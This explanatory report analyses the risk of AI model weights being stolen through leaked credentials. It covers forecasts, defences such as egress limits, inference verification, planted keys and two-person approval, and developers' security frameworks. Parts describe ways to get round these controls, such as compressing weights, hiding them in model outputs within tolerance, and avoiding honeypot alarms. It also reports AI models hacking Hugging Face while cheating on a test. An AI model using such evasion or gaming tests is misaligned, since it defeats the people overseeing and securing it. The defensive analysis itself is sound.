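The right-hand column gives the chance for an attacker who already has access, and it doesn't cover the step of copying the weights. It also counts only one year's leaks, although an engineer's account gives access to earlier leaks too, and GitGuardian's retests found that old secrets often still work.

The 89% is nevertheless too high, because it assumes that each key has the same independent chance of leading to the weights. Whether a key leads to them depends largely on how the company has arranged its permissions. Suppose that one company in ten is careless, so that 1 in 100 of its secrets leads to the weights, and that at the other nine none does. The average is still 1 in 1,000. But an attacker with 112 working secrets would reach the weights 67% of the time at the careless company and never at the other nine, however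 many secrets they had. The overall chance is then about 7% instead of 11%.

Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year and by the chance that an attempt succeeds. This method suits a determined thief better and shows how the risk grows with repeated attempts. Dean defines each security level as a 95% chance of withstanding one attempt by the matching grade of attacker to steal the weights within two months. If a company at level 3 faced ten attempts a year by crime syndicates, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 40% chance of losing its weights. The true figure would be lower because the attempts would meet the same defences and so wouldn't be quite independent.

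### Secrets that lead to more secrets

The formula counts one chance per secret of reaching the weights, but a secret may open a repository that contains others. If each used secret yields r further working secrets on average, and each of those yields r more, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the original number when r is below 1. That is twice the original number at r = 0.5 and ten times at r = 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the average total is limited only by how many new places the thief can search.

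Published rates give a rough idea of when that happens. A secret turned up in 32% of internal repositories, and about 12% of the secrets on exposed GitLab servers were live. If each leaking repository holds one secret, a thief who can read 26 private repositories would find one more live secret on average. Engineers at many companies can read far more than 26. But the new secret often gives access to systems the thief has already reached, so r falls as the intrusion goes on.

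In practice, r depends on how widely the company shares its code. A company that gives each engineer access to only a few repositories keeps r low even if its developers leak credentials as often as those at other companies.

### Are labs like the average committer?

The rate of 1.5 secrets per 100 commits comes from public GitHub, where students and hobbyists publish alongside companies. A lab's professional engineers and paid scanners should lower its rate, but keeping its code private may raise it, since internal repositories have a higher leak rate than public ones.

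Experts disagree about how well labs protect themselves. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said many labs still had security closer to that of a university or a startup. Several outside estimates put the leading developers at about SL3. Both views could be right if the strongest companies are well ahead of the rest, in which case no single leak rate would describe all AI labs.

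The calculation also uses only the lab's own commits, so it misses leaks at the lab's suppliers. *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*, a 2026 newsletter issue, describes the theft of data from Mercor, a company that supplies human experts' work to AI developers. The stolen data included internal data that could help someone impersonate those experts. Scanning a lab's repositories would not have detected this theft.

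### AI on both sides

Commits co-written with Claude Code leaked secrets at an average rate of 3.2 per 100 in 2025. At that rate, the hypothetical lab would leak 16,000 secrets a year instead of 7,500. By December the rate had fallen back to the human level, so growth in the number of commits may now matter more than the leak rate.

Agents also make attackers more capable. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own while trying to cheat on a test. They used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Attackers with models like these could follow up every leaked key instead of only the obviously valuable ones, which would raise the access share. They would also need leaked keys less, because they would have other ways in. Total risk would rise, and leaked secrets would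 account for a smaller part of it.

Defenders also use AI, which can expose secrets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company analysed the intrusion with an open-weight model on its own servers. Sending the attack data to an outside AI provider would also have sent the credentials it referred to.

### Published estimates of weight theft

Forecasters have mostly asked about theft by any route, so leaked secrets would account for only part of their figures.

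Dean reports the most quoted result, which comes from a workshop on AI security in Berkeley on 16 November 2024. Of 27 people who answered, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030, four were neutral, and two disagreed. The resulting 78% is the share of people who agreed, and nobody at the workshop gave a probability. If "most likely" means a chance above 50%, those 21 answers imply a chance of 13% a year or more for US companies taken together. People who attend AI security workshops are more likely than most specialists to worry about weight theft.

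In a second poll, in January 2025, ten people gave a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. In Dean's scenario, China steals a leading US model early that year, but this is a plot point informed by Dean's judgement, with no probability attached.

Prediction markets do give probabilities. On 9 May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* gave a 41% chance that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack had taken the weights of one of its proprietary models. The market had 36 traders, who bet play money. With less than eight months left, 41% is equivalent to 56% a year, or about 18% a year for each company. One commenter noted that no such disclosure had come in the market's first two and a half years. If the yearly rate had been 56% throughout,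 the chance of no disclosure in that time would have been only about 13%.

Two automated traders in the same market argued for 18% and 25%. One pointed out that a theft has to succeed, involve the weights and become public, and that companies would rather not announce it. The same trader cited Dean's scenario as a reason to expect a theft in 2027 instead of 2026, so these sources aren't independent.

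Prediction markets with few traders are even less informative. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…* stood at 50% in December 2025 with three traders.

Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* (2026) is about a single past event, the break-in at Hugging Face. In September, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents had taken any of OpenAI's weights. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available…* (2022) is about OPT-175B, which Meta had shared with researchers. On that question, 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a leak or hack by the end of 2022. Neither happened, but another Meta model leaked the following year.

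The table converts the estimates to a yearly chance, assuming a constant rate.

| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop reported by Dean, 2024 | Theft by a state from any US company | At least 13%, for 21 of 27 people |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Disclosed theft from any of four companies | 56% |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Public leak or hack of one model | 1.5% |
| Invented lab | A thief reaches one company's weights through a leaked secret, before copying | 0.4% to 7% |

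None of these comes from a large panel of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and to $70 billion if rapidly. The reported results include no forecast of weight theft.

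The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that no thefts of weights had been documented up to December 2025, which is another check on these estimates. Five frontier developers over the preceding three years make 15 company-years. If each company had the 18% yearly chance of theft that the Manifold price implies, the chance of no thefts in that time would be about 5%. It would be about a third at 7% a year and about 95% at 0.4%, the two ends of the invented lab's range. If any theft would have become public, the record is strong evidence against the market's figure and favours the lower end of the lab's range over the upper end by about three to one.

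## Security practices for AI developers and the evidence for them

An AI developer can reduce the risk of weight theft through leaked secrets by leaking fewer secrets, revoking leaked ones sooner, limiting what each account can access, or making the weights slow to copy. Developers publish lists of the practices they use but very little about how well they work, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of companies.

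### Leaking fewer secrets

GitHub's push protection scans commits as a developer uploads them and rejects the upload if it recognises a key. The developer then has to remove the key from the commit, or override the block and give a reason, for example that the key is a test value. A scanner on the developer's laptop can catch the key earlier, but the developer can skip it by adding one option to a command.

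GitGuardian partly credits push protection for the 6% fall in secrets per public commit in 2025, but this is weak evidence because many other things changed that year. The scanner tests by Basak and colleagues give a better idea of what to expect. At the accuracy they measured, GitHub's scanner would block about 2,700 of the invented lab's 7,500 leaks in 500,000 commits and wrongly stop a developer about 900 times. Gitleaks would block about 6,600 leaks but raise at least as many false alarms, or one for every 76 commits. The real number of false alarms would probably be higher, because the tests used repositories with many secrets, and a scanner looks more precise when there is more to find.

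People who see many false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this happening with automated monitors that flagged flawed training environments. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use. A developer who faces a deadline and can override an alarm has a stronger motive to dismiss it.

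Push protection covers only code, so it misses secrets that staff paste into chat. Scanners there normally check a message after other people can already read it.

A secrets manager stores secrets centrally and supplies them to programs when needed, so developers don't have to paste them into files. It also records who requested each secret. But GitGuardian found in its 2024 data that about 5% of the public repositories that used a secrets manager still leaked a secret, slightly more than public repositories in general. This is not a fair test of secrets managers, since a project that needs one has more secrets to leak than a project that connects to no other services. It does show that developers who have a safe place for secrets still put some of them elsewhere, for instance while testing.

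A secrets manager concentrates risk. A program must prove its identity to the manager, and if it does so with a password, anyone who steals that password can fetch every secret the program can. Workload identity federation removes the need to store that password, but malicious code inside the program could still request secrets from the manager.

### Cutting the time a leaked secret works

GitHub and AWS already react to leaked keys automatically. A company can do the same for its own secrets with a program that revokes and replaces a secret as soon as a scanner confirms it has leaked. It is hard to know what will stop working when a secret is revoked, and this concern made OpenAI wait 30 days to revoke its Mac certificate. Companies that replace their secrets on a regular schedule can find out what depends on each one before an attack.

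Revocation can't start until somebody knows about the leak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The contractors' route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, so halving the response time would have shortened the exposure by at most 45 minutes.

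Short-lived secrets expire even if nobody notices that they have leaked. Thieves can still use them before they expire, as the 2026 attacks on CI jobs showed, but a cap on outgoing traffic limits how much they can copy in that time. If a token lasts an hour and data can leave the network at no more than 10 megabits a second, a thief can copy 4.5 gigabytes before the token expires. Copying two terabytes of model weights would take about 444 such tokens, each of which leaves a record. The drawback is that if the system issuing the tokens fails, nothing that depends on it can log in.

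Hardware keys protect people's logins. The employee plugs in or taps a small device holding a private key that never leaves it. The device signs a challenge that includes the website's address, so a signature collected by a fake login page won't work on the real site. Google has said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had a confirmed phishing of their work accounts after it began requiring these devices in early 2017. Google is a good test because it is large and attackers target it constantly, although it had no comparison group.

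A hardware key proves who is logging in, but the website then gives the browser an ordinary token, which a thief can steal. The Hacktron researchers didn't need employees' hardware keys because they took tokens from logins that had already happened. Some systems also tie the token to the device, so that it works only with a fresh signature, but malware on the employee's computer can still use the token from there.

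### Limiting what a stolen account can reach

The worked calculation for the invented lab depended heavily on the access share, the fraction of used secrets that lead to an account able to read the weights. To find it, a company needs an inventory of every person and program that can read the weights, directly or indirectly.

Suppose a company allows 20 researchers to read the weights. Three administrators can grant that access, and another 40 engineers can change the code of a program that loads the weights. A thief could start from any of these 63 accounts. Backups, emergency access and old test copies can add more. The list of such accounts goes out of date whenever someone changes a permission, so a program has to rebuild it continuously.

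In early April 2026, Anthropic started a company-wide effort to harden its defences. Among the results, it lists a reduction in the number of human and automated accounts with standing access, meaning permission held even when not in use, to systems that contain weights or customer data. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had this access before or after the reduction.

#### Separate research and production

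A company can keep research and production in separate accounts that don't trust each other's logins, so that a researcher's stolen token does not work on the servers that handle customer requests. The Hacktron break-in involved systems without such a boundary, and tokens from a help forum also worked on ChatGPT. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stopped at the staff messaging systems, which is consistent with a working boundary.

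Boundaries tend to fail at the services that both sides share, such as a common login system or build server. OpenAI removed some potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment in 2026, and Anthropic has also retired shared internal services. One link has to remain, because a finished model must move from research to production. The account that moves it can read the weights on both sides, so it needs the closest protection.

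Developers can also separate permission to use a model from permission to read its files. The contractors who got an API key at Anthropic could run Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, but took no weights.

#### Two people to approve

Two-person approval prevents anyone from opening the weights alone, but how much it helps depends on how many people are eligible to take part. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of taking over any one eligible account in a year, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the thief takes over enough accounts to open the weights.

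| Eligible people | One account is enough | Two accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% |

The second approval cuts the risk tenfold when five people are eligible, but it hardly matters when a hundred are, because the thief will probably collect two accounts anyway. The figures in the right-hand column are somewhat too high, since the thief has to control both accounts at the same time. They also leave out the easier method of taking over one account and asking an honest colleague to approve the request. Colleagues who approve dozens of routine requests a day may not look closely.

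Servers can't wait for two people whenever they load a model, so the security plans Anthropic published in October 2024 would instead require a second person to review the code those servers run. The plans would also remove permanent access to the weights and grant temporary access only after a hardware-key prompt, a written justification and an employee's approval. Anthropic still lists the plans on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, but describes them as non-binding (Anthropic, 2026).

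### Making the weights slow to copy

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a network. The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so at 10 megabits a second:

16,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds, or about 18.5 days

At the 5% daily chance of being noticed assumed for the invented lab, the thief would succeed 39% of the time.

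Compression considerably weakens defenses that rely on model weights being too large to transfer quickly. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those models still have to run fast. A thief can use slower methods that compress the weights further, because the files only have to be small while they cross the network. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports that such methods could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality.

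| Egress limit | 2 terabytes | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 11.6 days | 44 hours |

At 10 megabits a second, sixteenfold compression raises the thief's chance of success from 39% to 94%. The table overstates how much compression helps if the model is already stored compactly. Kimi K3's files use about four and a half bits per parameter, so compressing them to one bit per parameter would shrink them less than fivefold. The thief also needs time on powerful machines inside the network to do the compressing, which gives somebody another chance to notice.

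Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth from the environments that hold the company's model weights. By 2026, Anthropic's computing clusters also blocked all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI has designed the isolation of its research systems so that a thief or misbehaving model that takes over one workload or supporting service can't reach the internet with that access alone.

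Limits like these suit research clusters, which have little reason to send much data out, but they work poorly on servers that handle customer traffic. If a popular service sends out a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each, that is four terabytes of text a day, twice the size of the weights. A limit on total traffic high enough for the service to run would also let the weights through. Limits also have to exempt planned transfers, such as sending a new model to another data centre, and a thief who can redirect one of those transfers avoids the limit.

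#### Finding weights in ordinary traffic

A thief who controls an inference server could hide the weights in its answers, for example by letting the hidden data influence the choice of words. Research on detecting this has focused on checking that each answer is one the model would have given. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes a method in which a separate trusted machine re-runs a sample of requests and compares the results. The same model produces slightly different numbers on different machines, so the check has to allow for this, and a thief can hide a little data within the tolerance. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the method slowed the hidden copying by a factor of more than 200.

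If a thief could fill all four terabytes a day with weights, copying them would take half a day. Slowed 200 times, it would take 100 days, or about six days if the thief also compressed the weights sixteenfold. Hidden data has to pass for normal text, so even without the slowdown the copy would take much longer than half a day. The check needs extra computing power for the re-runs and a machine the thief doesn't control. It doesn't stop a thief who sends the files by another route.

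The compression researchers also tested defences. The cheapest was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that lets the developer show where a stolen copy came from. It can't prevent theft, and it helps only if the developer can examine the stolen copy.

#### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights only while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. Confidential computing also protects them while in use, with processors that keep their memory encrypted and decrypt data only inside the chip. Before the developer's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights, the chip has to prove cryptographically that it is genuine and is running approved software. An administrator of the machine, or an employee of the cloud company that owns it, sees only encrypted data.

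OpenAI proposed in 2024 that weights should stay encrypted until they reach the AI chip, and RAND also recommended confidential computing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists encryption at rest and in transit among its protections but not encryption in use, although OpenAI describes the list as incomplete.

The technique is somewhat slower and requires recent hardware. Researchers with physical access to servers have also broken several versions of it by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Someone who steals a login is unlikely to have such access, so the more relevant weakness is that the chip gives any software the company approves access to the weights. A thief who can change that software can therefore steal them.

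### Planting keys inside the company

Companies can detect intruders with planted keys like those researchers leave on public websites. Security staff put harmless keys in private repositories, in chat channels and on laptops, where no employee has a reason to use them, and treat any use as an intrusion. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights for the same purpose.

The strongest evidence comes from the Dragos study, in which planted secrets revealed thefts at three AI hosting companies that had not noticed them. The same method should also detect an intruder who searches private code. If one secret in 20 is planted, a thief who tries ten has a 40% chance of triggering an alert, and one who tries a hundred has more than a 99% chance.

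Fake credentials favour the defender against a thief who tests every secret, such as a worm. A more patient thief can try only the one or two secrets that look most useful, and can avoid AWS accounts known to belong to researchers, as some thieves in Unit 42's test seemed to do. Fake weights have a different problem, because backup programs and file scanners routinely open them. Defenders have to exempt those programs from the alarm, and a thief could then use one of the programs' accounts to open the files without triggering it.

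An alarm is more useful when the rate of outbound data transfer is also limited. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying behaviour by its own models. If an alarm about a thief came as quickly, the thief would have copied 225 gigabytes by then at one gigabit a second, but only about two at 10 megabits a second. Even if the weights were compressed a hundredfold, two gigabytes would hold only about a tenth of a two-terabyte model.

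### What the three developers have published

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish frameworks that tie stronger security to more capable models. The frameworks differ considerably in how clearly they name the attackers the security is meant to stop.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is now at version 3.3, from May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains that the original approach required stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights, for a model that passed a capability threshold. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has applied a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which aims to protect the weights against most attackers, such as criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The standard has never covered governments that target the company specifically.

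In May 2025, about a week before announcing that ASL-3 was in effect, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. Until then it had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. The change makes the standard easier to meet, and it removes a kind of attacker that RAND grouped with crime syndicates at SL3. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but its Risk Report from that month still described ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels and had an appendix on weight security.

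Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses RAND's scale but adopts only the goals of each level, not RAND's concrete measures. For models that could seriously help with cyberattacks, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google recommends "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends level 3 once AI substantially speeds up AI development, and level 4 once it can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams.

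Google stops at 2+ for different reasons depending on the risk. It accepts that capable states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it expects defenders to adapt if one were stolen and concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. This argument leaves out the possibility that a more capable thief could steal the model and sell or publish it.

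The framework also lets Google accept a lower level of security if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. This has some logic, since guarding one model achieves less if thieves can steal an equivalent one elsewhere. But if every developer followed the same rule, the least secure company would set the standard for the rest.

OpenAI's May 2026 framework includes approval by several people, detailed logs, staff screening and restricted outgoing traffic, but does not describe any class of outside attacker that these controls should stop. Under OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, models rated "High" triggered security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response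 to the top rating, "Critical". In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, and set stricter requirements for it at that point.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it aims to stop | Most attackers, including criminal groups and ordinary insiders | At 2+, insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | Insiders; no outside group named |
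| Attackers it excludes | States that target the company, sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state | None by name, but it argues against the cost of stopping states at 2+ | None stated |
| Who checks | A trust that can order outside review of Risk Reports | Internal reviews, penetration tests | Outside auditors, testers and internal reviews |

None of these checks shows the public whether a company would withstand the attackers it names. OpenAI cites SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits, which are common among software companies. An outside auditor confirms that the company runs the controls it describes and manages security systematically. This is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the company could stop a thief with $1 million and several months.

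Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Such a review doesn't necessarily test the defences. Of the three, Google relies most on internal checks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a newsletter analysis, praises the move to 2+ but calls the new governance section thin and finds limited accountability to outsiders.

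### What strict security costs

The usual objection to strict security is that it slows research, and developers' own accounts support this. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Much of this work aimed to contain OpenAI's own models rather than to protect weights.

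During its spring effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before going back to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The developers' best reply to the objection is that much of the disruption happened only once, and the controls stayed in place.

Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security around its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than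 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models.

The announcement is unusually direct evidence about a developer's security. Amodei wrote that the next generation of models required a higher standard than Anthropic had at the time, though the announcement doesn't show how far short the company was. The six-week delay is shorter than the spring effort, so it may be long enough to tighten existing controls but not to build the kind of isolated network that SL5 calls for.

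Opinions differ on how much the six-week delay matters. Amodei calls it very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both can be right, because Amodei is considering a company's place in a race and the forecasters are estimating the whole field's progress. Under the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used the time for other work anyway, which outsiders can't check.

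Another objection is that people get around controls that slow them down. A researcher who waits a day for permission to load a model has a reason to keep a private copy, which may have none of the original's protections. The contractors at Anthropic's suppliers bypassed their restrictions to get access to better models. Bypasses can also be accidental, such as when employees run AI agents with weaker safeguards than their company now requires, which Anthropic is building controls to prevent among its staff.

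Anthropic's 2024 plans address this with better tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights. Researchers have less reason to avoid the approved route if it is also the quickest. Other controls don't rely on cooperation. For example, a network that blocks outgoing traffic by default stops a researcher from copying two terabytes to a home computer. Companies can also limit the slowest procedures to the few people who handle the complete weight files of the strongest models, and let everyone else work with smaller models whose theft would matter little.
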